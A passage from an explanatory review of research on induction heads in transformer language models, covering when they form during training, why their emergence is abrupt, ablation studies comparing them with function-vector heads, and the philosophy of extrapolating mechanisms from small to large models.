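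The learning rate may be another reason. In the 2022 small models it rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so if the increase was linear, it had reached only a quarter of its maximum at 0.37 billion. The schedule probably doesn't trigger the phase change, but it could delay it, since small steps early on would delay anything the model has to learn. Aoyama and colleagues raised the learning rate over just the first 1% of training, about 10 million tokens, and used the same maximum in all the models they trained themselves, so the formula doesn't capture the learning rate's effect.

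The data best support context size as the explanation. A context of 8,192 is four times the largest one in the fit, and the number of updates had almost stopped falling by 2,048. If it stopped falling altogether at 1,024, the 2022 models would need the 970 updates listed in the table for a batch size of 128. At about 1.05 million tokens per update, that is 1.0 billion tokens, the start of the reported window. This calculation is rough, but it shows that saturation alone could explain the gap.

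The timing claim therefore holds for models trained with the same batch and context size. Larger ones form induction heads after about as many updates as smaller ones, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters. Different settings can change the timing a lot, and a developer who uses larger batches for a larger model should expect the heads to form after more tokens. The 2022 models all formed induction heads within a few billion tokens of each other, probably in part because their settings were similar. The later window reported for the full-scale models isn't good evidence that size delays the heads, because those models had so few checkpoints at that stage.

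### What the training text must contain

Induction helps prediction only if pairs of tokens recur. With contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, more than 95% of the sequences contained no repeated pair, and no head scored above what random attention could produce.

The limit on learning induction in short contexts comes from the text rather than the length. Tom Lieberum, commenting on the work of Olsson and colleagues, reported that models easily learn induction with a context of four tokens when the data are artificial and make induction useful.

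To separate repetition from context size, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected sequences to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. No induction heads formed when the share was 30%. Above that, more repetition made the scores rise more steeply and end higher, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. Context size affects the timing as well as the steepness and final level, presumably because a longer sequence contains more repeated pairs and puts more tokens into each update.

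They then split repetition into two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by something that followed it before. Take this ten-word sequence:

*the cat sat while the dog saw the cat run*

Three of the ten words are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is 0.3. The new word "dog" follows the second "the", while "cat" follows the third, as it did an earlier "the". The repeated "cat" is followed by "run" instead of "sat". One repeat in three is followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is 0.33.

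The researchers generated text with 60 combinations of the two quantities, using the statistics of real word pairs, and trained a two-layer model on each. They then fitted a curve to the best prefix-matching score. The curve predicts a score of 0.5 along the line

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The required reliability falls from 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01 to 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.9. Heads never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however many tokens were repeats, since copying what came last time would nearly always be wrong.

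These thresholds don't carry over to natural text. In the researchers' web text, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of only 0.07. The line would require a reliability of 0.30 at that frequency, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 did form induction heads. One likely reason is that real repetition is uneven. The standard deviation of reliability across sequences, 0.09, exceeds the mean, and a minority of very repetitive passages may be largely responsible for the heads forming. The generated text had the same rate everywhere, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open how realistic that is.

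The last set of experiments used text generated from artificial rules for which token follows which. When the text repeated often, induction heads formed as long as the current token carried some information about the next. Near the threshold, they formed only if the tokens also fell into categories whose members behaved similarly and followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Natural language has both properties. When neighbouring tokens were independent, no head got a high prefix-matching score, although some of the other measures still improved.

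Ordinary language models meet these conditions easily. Reliability in the same web text rises from 0.07 at 64 tokens to 0.14 at 1,024. At 1,024 tokens it is 0.54 in the Pile, the more varied collection used to train the Pythia models. The Pythia models thus differ from the others in data as well as size, and the formula has no term for this difference in data. The conditions depend on the text and its length, so a larger model trained on the same text meets them just as a small one does.

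### Why formation is abrupt

Induction heads improve suddenly after a delay, even though the text supplies repeated pairs from the first update. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a 2024 paper by researchers at University College London and Google DeepMind, explains the delay and the jump by the way the parts of the circuit depend on each other.

Suppose a model has to learn three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², training changes a at the rate

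(1 − abc) × bc

When all three numbers are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. When they reach 0.5, it is about 0.22, or 22 times as fast. Each number grows slowly while the others are small, because raising one factor then barely changes the product. The result is a long plateau followed by a jump. If b and c are held at 1 from the start, the rate is 1 − a, and a approaches its final value quickly and smoothly.

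The researchers applied the same idea to a real circuit. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences with two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

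In further runs with a single second-layer head, they fixed some parts of the computation at their finished state from the beginning, which they call clamping, and watched how the rest was learned:

| Fixed from the start | Still to be learned | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 updates |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
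| the whole first layer | matching and copying | a drop over about 75,000 updates |
| copying | the first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 updates |
| the first layer and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
| the first layer and matching | copying | smooth |

The jump thus seems to require at least two unfinished parts that depend on each other. The researchers identify three: writing each token's identity into the next position, matching the current token against those records, and copying the result to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

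The division also explains why some data delay the heads. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of image, while copying took longer when there were more labels. A language model with a larger vocabulary has more tokens to copy, so the researchers suggest that it might form induction heads later. Aoyama and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to matter, but they didn't vary it in the models behind their formula.

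A simpler strategy that already works fairly well can also delay the formation of induction heads. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that learn to predict sequences of symbols generated by random rules. At first the models predict every symbol with equal probability. They then learn to favour symbols that have been common in the sequence so far, and later switch quite suddenly to counting which symbols have followed the current one. The researchers found evidence that the intermediate solution delays the final one.

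### What theory says about size and context

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the order in which the parts appear. They analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that sees N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must produce that item's label. They proved that a model starting with all its weights at zero uses only 19 independent directions during training, however many weights it has. In their experiments, just three of these directions made up the induction head, corresponding to the three parts above.

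The proof about timing assumes that only those three change and that the queried pair comes last. Copying to the output then emerges first, after a time proportional to N. An untrained attention layer averages over everything in the context, so the right label makes up about 1/N of its output, and passing on even this small signal is better than outputting nothing.

The model learns the matching step second. The first layer, still untrained, averages over the preceding tokens, so each label's position also contains a faint trace of its own item. The second layer can match against this trace, but the signal is even weaker, and the time required grows with N². The model learns to attend to the previous token last, and does so quickly because the steps that follow it in the circuit can now make full use of it. The model therefore learns the circuit's steps in the reverse of the order in which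 they run.

This partly explains why size matters so little. In the simplified model, the number of weights is 28 times the square of the vector length D. Doubling D from 64 to 128 raises the number of weights from about 115,000 to 459,000, but the bound on formation time depends only on N. An induction head needs only a few coordinated changes, and a wider model needs the same ones. The proof doesn't cover extra layers and heads, which larger models also have. In the image experiment, a second layer with eight heads learned faster than one with a single head, so adding heads can help when there are very few. The smallest model used for the formula already had 16 heads, and perhaps adding more beyond that helps little.

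The theory and the formula give opposite predictions about context size. According to Muşat and colleagues, doubling the number of pairs should roughly quadruple the training time, whereas under the formula, doubling the context reduces the number of updates by about a third.

The difference probably comes from how the models are trained. Muşat and colleagues train on only the last prediction in each sequence, so a longer context only adds distractors. Language models learn from predictions at every position, so a longer context also provides more tokens and more repeated pairs per update. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits level off while the search keeps getting harder, so a long enough context would delay the heads. In experiments with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, they saw signs of this reversal at the longest contexts, but they don't know whether it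 is systematic. If it is, the formula will be increasingly inaccurate for models trained on long documents, regardless of their size.

### The training examples behind the heads

The experiments on clamping and the proof both use artificial tasks. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead asks which parts of a real training set build induction heads. It estimates how much each training example z contributes to a head with the formula

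influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on the example, and f measures how well the head performs induction. The gradients, ∇, give the direction in the head's parameters along which each quantity changes fastest, and H describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. An example gets a high value if training on it would move the head's parameters towards better induction.

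Such estimates can be wrong, so the researchers checked them by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those examples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples made little difference.

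Much of the influential text is repetitive and not very readable, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries, program code, and strings that repeat the same few letters dozens of times. The top 10% of examples account for up to half of the total positive influence. But the models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed these examples or repeated them. The examples affect how fast the heads form, but the heads eventually form without them.

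The researchers found no sign that an unusually helpful batch causes the jump. Influential examples were spread evenly over the training period they analysed, and examples from updates 1,000 to 1,100 or 1,900 to 2,000 worked when moved into the window from 1,400 to 1,500. Even when 95% of the examples in that window were masked, so that the model learned nothing from them, the induction scores continued to rise noticeably.

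The researchers conclude that training builds up steadily towards a threshold, and that influential examples help the model reach it sooner. This fits the clamping experiments, in which parts that improve gradually produce a sudden gain once they are all good enough to work together. It also roughly agrees with the formula, in which the heads form when a weighted count of updates reaches a constant. Models trained with larger batches need more tokens to form the heads, so the count isn't simply a number of tokens.

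Influential training examples found with a small model can help induction heads form faster in a larger one. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the 14-million-parameter model's most influential examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training of the 160-million-parameter model, which is 11 times the size, raised its induction score at the end of the test period from 0.508 to 0.558. Text based on the larger model's own influential examples raised it only to 0.521. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers only inspected the influential examples and did no retraining, so whether the method works at those sizes is still open.

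The retraining experiments also affected in-context learning, which the researchers measured as the difference between the average loss on the first 50 tokens and the loss on later tokens. This difference grew more slowly when they delayed the heads and faster when they promoted them. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the researchers changed when the heads formed by altering the amount of highly repetitive training text, which could also teach a model other ways to use its context. They acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

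## How much of in-context learning induction heads account for in larger models

In 2022 there was little direct evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because Olsson and colleagues had ablated heads only in small ones. In 2024, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*.

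They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages recorded on unrelated text. One per cent is about 10 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads and 23 of InternLM2-20B's 2,304. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

Most of the tasks used made-up labels. In the repetition task, the prompt labeled repeating sequences, such as Q A Q A, as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar", and the model had to label a new sequence. In the word-pair tasks, the label depended on the kinds of words in the pair, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two labels and 25% with four.

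| Task | Model | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 10 examples | Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repetition, 10 examples | InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
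| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | InternLM2-20B | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Removing ten induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the repetition task by 32 percentage points, while removing random heads lowered it by 5. Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective. On that task, removing induction heads amounting to 1% of all heads reduced the improvement by 64% in Llama-3-8B, while removing random heads reduced it by 12%. Most of the other tasks showed the same pattern, but detecting hate speech did not.

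They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Doing this to 1% of the heads reduced performance about as much as removing those heads, which suggests that the heads matter because of where they attend.

These results seem to confirm the 2022 claim and extend it to few-shot accuracy, although a head that scores well on repeated random tokens may do something else on a prompt full of solved examples.

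### Function-vector heads

A function vector is a list of numbers that represents the task shown by a prompt's examples. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. discovered such vectors independently. To obtain one, researchers take certain heads, called function-vector heads, average each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving antonyms, and add the averages together. If they add this vector to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt with no examples of antonyms, the model still tends to answer with an antonym.

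Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads in three steps:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for a task and calculated each head's average output.
2. They shuffled the answers among the solved examples, so that a prompt about capitals might begin "Peru: Oslo, Norway: Lima" and no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

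function-vector score = P(right answer, head's output replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt only)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's score on that prompt is 0.06. A head that carries no information about the task should score about zero.

Function-vector heads also exist in much larger models. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used a similar method to locate them in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and found that only a few heads had a measurable effect. The vectors represented the format of the prompt as well as the task. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B was about to translate "salty" into French. Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while adding one from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability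 of an opening bracket by 53 points.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each type, they took the 2% of heads with the highest scores. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%.

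The scores are nevertheless correlated, which can make an ablation misleading. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on the function-vector score.

Suppose a model with 1,000 heads gets 70% of few-shot cases right. Removing 20 random heads lowers its accuracy to 68%, and removing the 20 strongest induction heads lowers it to 50%. Two of those 20 induction heads are also function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, so the 18-point difference may not come from induction alone. If a researcher keeps those two and removes the next two induction heads on the list instead, accuracy falls only to 67%. Nearly all of the original drop therefore came from the two function-vector heads, and the heads that only perform induction contributed little.

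As researchers remove more induction heads, it gets harder to isolate the effect of those heads, because researchers may also remove function-vector heads. For example, removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations twice. In the first round, they removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, strictly in order of score. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more. The two effects converged as they removed more heads.

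In the second round, the researchers left in place any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and any function-vector head that was also among the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it severely. The gap between the two widened with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, both kinds of head had mattered about equally. The conclusions were the same when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output instead of an average.

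The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score selects heads that make right answers more probable in few-shot prompts, while the induction score selects heads by their attention on random tokens. The first method should therefore find more heads that matter for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others.

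The exclusion also can't show why a head that scores high on both measures is useful. The head may copy, represent the task, or do both. But the large effect of function-vector heads doesn't depend on how we classify such heads, because it remains when the strongest induction heads are left in place.

Blocking attention, as Crosbie and Shutova did, doesn't remove the confound either. In their letter tasks, they blocked attention to earlier labels, colons and line breaks, but function-vector heads may need to attend to those labels too. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models and examined the heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples. The heads that supported the right answer gave 34 to 52% of their attention to those labels. If some of Crosbie and Shutova's heads worked this way, blocking the "induction pattern" would have disabled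 them.

### Tasks that copying can solve

The clearest evidence that induction heads remain important comes from Saanum and colleagues' tests on artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models' performance fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model's dropped sharply. The same happened with more complex sequences, in which the chunks formed larger repeating units.

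In these sequences, every token the model has to predict has already appeared in the prompt, so it only has to choose the right occurrence to copy from. All of Crosbie and Shutova's labels were also in the prompt. But most of Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks come from a collection that includes many tasks like naming capitals, where the model has to supply the answer itself. The three sets of results are compatible because induction heads can be essential for continuing a pattern of random tokens and still contribute little to an average over tasks when many of them can't be solved by copying.

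The share of a model's few-shot accuracy that comes from induction heads therefore depends on the mix of tasks. It would probably be much larger on a test made up mostly of labelling problems with arbitrary labels.

How much induction heads contribute also depends on a model's architecture and training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer with 36 layers. Another started with fewer layers and grew to 36 by duplicating some of them during training. The third was a looped model that applied one block of eight layers twice. Removing the highest-ranked induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, and also raised their loss on later tokens more. In the grown model, most of the strong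 induction heads descended from heads that already acted as induction heads early in training, before their layers were copied.

### What ablation can miss

If removing a head changes little, the head may have contributed little, or other heads may have made up for the loss, and the ablation alone can't distinguish the two. This makes the trend with model size hard to interpret, because larger models have more heads that could compensate. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, compared with 48 in Pythia-70M. Removing induction heads could therefore have less effect in the larger model even if they contribute just as much to in-context learning.

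Removing up to 20% of the heads at once makes it less likely that other heads will compensate for the missing ones, since many of the potential substitutes are removed too. It doesn't rule out substitutes that start to act like induction heads only after the others are gone. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model may have had such a backup, or it may always have used a second method alongside induction.

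Llama-3.1-8B shows signs of compensating for lost induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed between one and ten of the model's strongest induction heads. Removing three improved its performance on letter tasks of the kinds Crosbie and Shutova used. On tasks that depended on the meaning of words, the model seemed able to recover from the loss of some heads. The improvement on the letter tasks is hard to reconcile with the large drops in Llama-3-8B. The two experiments differed in the model version, the number of heads removed and the method of removal, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

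Ablating a whole group can also hide large contributions that point in opposite directions. Wang gave Pythia models four examples of number pairs labelled A or B according to an unstated rule, such as whether the two numbers add up to more than 7. Among the heads that responded to the example labels, some supported the right label and others suppressed it. Wang measured the effect of removing each group on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong label. In one setting with Pythia-410M, the results were:

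| Heads removed | Change in log ratio |
|---|---|
| supporting heads | −0.25 |
| suppressing heads | +0.29 |
| both groups | about 0 |

Someone who had removed only the combined group might have concluded that these heads were irrelevant to the task. Removing a group of induction heads could mislead in the same way, although Wang didn't test that. The result also depends on the measure used. In another setting, removing both groups lowered the log ratio by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points, because small shifts changed some answers from wrong to right while larger shifts elsewhere left the answers unchanged. The models were not very good at these tasks even with all their heads intact. In the setting shown in the table, the intact model's accuracy was 54.6%, and guessing would give 50%.

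An intervention can also lower accuracy by disrupting the model. In InternLM2-20B, removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task from 88.1% to 72.5%, while blocking only part of their attention lowered it to 61.2%. Removing a head takes away its whole contribution, so the partly blocked heads must have added something harmful to cause the extra drop. Some of the drop after an ablation may likewise come from disruption rather than the loss of a useful mechanism.

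### Training with copying suppressed

Ablating heads in a trained model also doesn't show whether the model needed induction heads to learn its other abilities. Şahin and colleagues tested this by changing the training.

The researchers left out the loss at every position where a model could have predicted the right token by copying from earlier in the text. In "the cat sat while the cat slept", the second "cat" doesn't count towards the loss, because "the cat" has occurred before. The second "the" still counts, since "while the" is new. The model still receives the full text as input. The researchers call the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

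They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and the other, the Hapax model, with this rule, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and its prefix matching developed gradually instead of in a jump.

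Scoring fewer tokens doesn't explain why the Hapax model copies so poorly. The researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied 93.5% of the time, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model.

On 34 tasks testing abstractive few-shot learning, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%, with five examples each. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the Hapax model scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Under this stricter test, abstractive few-shot learning also appeared at a similar point in training in both models. The Hapax model developed function-vector heads too, and they remained important for its performance on these tasks.

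The higher score of 22.1% may come from avoiding repeated answers rather than from a better grasp of tasks. During Hapax training, a token that has already followed the current one is never the right answer at a position that counts toward the loss, so the model learns to avoid such tokens. In a few-shot prompt, these are the answers that followed earlier colons. Avoiding them helps when the researchers have excluded the right answer from the examples, but hurts when one example contains it. The results on three tasks about whole sentences fit this explanation. When the examples no longer included the right answer, the Hapax model's average rose from 9.4% to 18.1%, while the ordinary model's fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

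The experiment shows that a model can acquire a fair amount of abstractive few-shot learning without the usual burst of induction heads, but not that it could do so with no induction at all, because the Hapax model still copied to some extent. A stricter version also masked tokens that resembled earlier ones, which removed 52.5% of the loss and reduced copying by 89%. In the standard test, that model did worse than the ordinary one on 17 of the 24 tasks with a clear difference, but it did better on 16 of 26 when the right answer was excluded from the examples. Because it had also lost more than half of its training signal, its weaker results may not be due to the reduced copying.

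Absolute accuracy was low throughout, and neither 1-billion-parameter model exceeded about 6% on word translation. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends, but it is still unknown whether more advanced few-shot abilities could develop in the same way.

### Training with extra copying

If induction heads were the bottleneck in few-shot learning, more practice at copying should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with short artificial snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 in the original order for one group of models, in reverse for another, and in an order chosen at random for each snippet for a third. The chance of adding a snippet before a piece of natural text fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero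 at the end. A fourth group saw only natural text, and all models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

The snippets made little difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text alone did best. The researchers then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and recorded the relative change in the average score on these tasks. For the 1-billion-parameter models they found:

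| Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| with copies in the original order | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| with reversed copies | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| with both kinds | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produced induction heads that the model depended on, while the snippets produced more redundant ones. The pattern fits that explanation, but the head counts fit less well. At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets led to slightly more induction heads. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had 12 heads with a positive copying score among those examined, compared with six in the model trained on copies in the original order.

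The ablations are also noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing random heads improved the score by 17%. Sabry and Belz also didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so the 19.5% drop is ambiguous in the same way as Crosbie and Shutova's results. Their finding that extra training on copying didn't improve few-shot learning is firmer. But that may be partly because the snippets replaced natural text, which also made these models worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

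### What remains of the claim about token loss

Olsson and colleagues' claim was about the token-loss difference, and it partly holds for that measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, even when they left the overlapping heads in place. But the gap between the two effects shrank as the models grew, and the result doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference.

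In Yin and Steinhardt's models below about 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no more effect on the token-loss difference than removing random heads. This is puzzling because in the 2022 ablations, induction heads appeared to provide almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. The two results don't strictly conflict, since Yin and Steinhardt's models had MLP layers and the exclusion left in place heads that scored highly on both measures.

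Şahin and colleagues explain why the measure is so closely tied to induction. Nearly a third of the tokens in their training text could be predicted by copying, so a model that learns to copy improves its loss at many late positions at once. The ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped early in training, as in 2022, while the Hapax model's worsened. When the researchers calculated the token-loss difference only from positions where copying could not give the right token, the ordinary model no longer showed a jump, and the two models did not differ significantly.

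The abrupt gain in in-context learning reported in 2022 was thus largely a gain in copying. This supports the claim that induction heads caused the gain, but makes the gain much less informative about other kinds of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had assumed that general loss and performance on specific tasks improve together on average. The evidence is against that assumption for few-shot tasks that copying can't solve. In models above 1 billion parameters, it is also against the claim that induction heads account for most of the performance on those tasks.

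### Induction as a step towards later mechanisms

Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning indirectly, by helping a model develop the function-vector heads it later relies on. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising for the rest of training.

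Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the heads that ended up as induction heads had been function-vector heads earlier.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that training replaces the simpler mechanism with a more effective one. This fits the order in which the two kinds of head appear during training, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with another mechanism, and its induction score declines because the head does several jobs. If so, function-vector heads with no significant induction score should matter less, but removing them hurts few-shot accuracy a great deal. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first conjecture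 and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training.

The Hapax experiment comes close to such a test, and its results count against a strong version of the idea. Function-vector heads developed even though strong induction heads were almost absent. The early rise in few-shot accuracy doesn't depend on strong induction heads either, since the Hapax model began to solve abstractive tasks at a similar time. But weaker prefix matching remained, and it may have been enough for both.

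Şahin and colleagues also found that some heads are biased towards prefix matching before training. They took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into a model with random parameters. The highest prefix-matching score of any later head rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most strongly were also among the top five in the fully trained model. Some heads may therefore pass through an induction stage because their starting parameters make matching easy, whether or not this helps with what they learn afterwards.

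The two mechanisms may instead share parts. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a two-layer transformer on a task where copying was useless. Each sequence showed four items with labels and then asked for the label of a new item. Three different sets of labels were possible, so the model had to work out from the examples which set applied. Its accuracy rose in three steps:

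| Accuracy | What the model used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | only the item in the question |
| about 75% | that item and the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to |
| 100% | complete pairs of items and labels |

In the last stage, the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second layer then used these pairs to identify the task rather than to copy a label. The model could not benefit from copying at any point, so it didn't need to learn induction before reaching this stage.

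*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also describes a mechanism in larger models that is similar in structure to induction heads. When a prompt's examples show sums that are all one too high, certain heads pass on the operation "add one" rather than a token. The researchers found the mechanism's components in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and weaker signs of some of them in Mistral-7B. These heads did not overlap with the function-vector heads, so more than one kind of mechanism with a similar structure may contribute to few-shot learning.

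Some changes also come much later in training than the first function-vector heads. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models invented word endings with their meanings, such as *-or* for "big" and *-nak* for "many". The prompts showed three of the four possible combinations and asked for the missing one. Copying the ending of the most similar example gives a wrong answer that is easy to recognise. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

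In OLMo-2-7B, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the most similar example did somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training, but accuracy didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues also continued training a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, with a penalty on ten heads, each of which favoured the copied answer. These heads were selected by their effect on the output, so they weren't necessarily induction heads. The penalty almost completely stopped them from attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct word. Models did learn to produce the correct word when trained on artificial documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests to combine them.

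## What justifies carrying a mechanism over to larger models, compared with other circuits

Olsson and colleagues argued by analogy from small models to large ones but gave no rule for when such an inference is sound. Biologists face the same problem when they test a substance on rats to learn what it does to people, and philosophers of science have long argued about what could justify the inference.

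### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy is to assume that whatever holds in rats also holds in people, unless someone knows of a relevant difference. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott notes the awkward consequence that the inference becomes easier to justify the less researchers know about the two species, because they can name fewer differences.

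If researchers instead extrapolated only when they knew that the same mechanism operates in both species, they would already have to know the mechanism in people, and would no longer need the rats. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this problem for animal research in the 1990s, and Steel named it the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, adds that a good justification for extrapolating must also work when the two species differ in ways that affect the outcome.

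Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each stage of the mechanism in rats, then compare rats with people only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. If the earlier stages can affect the result only through one later stage, researchers can compare that stage and skip the earlier ones.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, which causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. All three species, rats, mice and people, metabolize it similarly in the first phase, but only mice detoxify it very effectively in the second. Cultured human cells also develop the same kind of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. He concludes that the rat is the better guide to people, although nobody has run a trial exposing people to aflatoxin.

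Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle. Steel relies on human data both for the stages that turned out to be similar and for the stage that might have differed, which in their view makes the rat studies redundant.

They also doubt that researchers usually know the mechanism well enough. Doctors expected certain drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths. In a trial, 4.5% of patients on two of these drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo. The drugs had set off a second mechanism that no one suspected. Howick and colleagues add that mechanisms found under tight laboratory control may behave differently elsewhere, and that some drugs occasionally cause the condition they are meant to treat.

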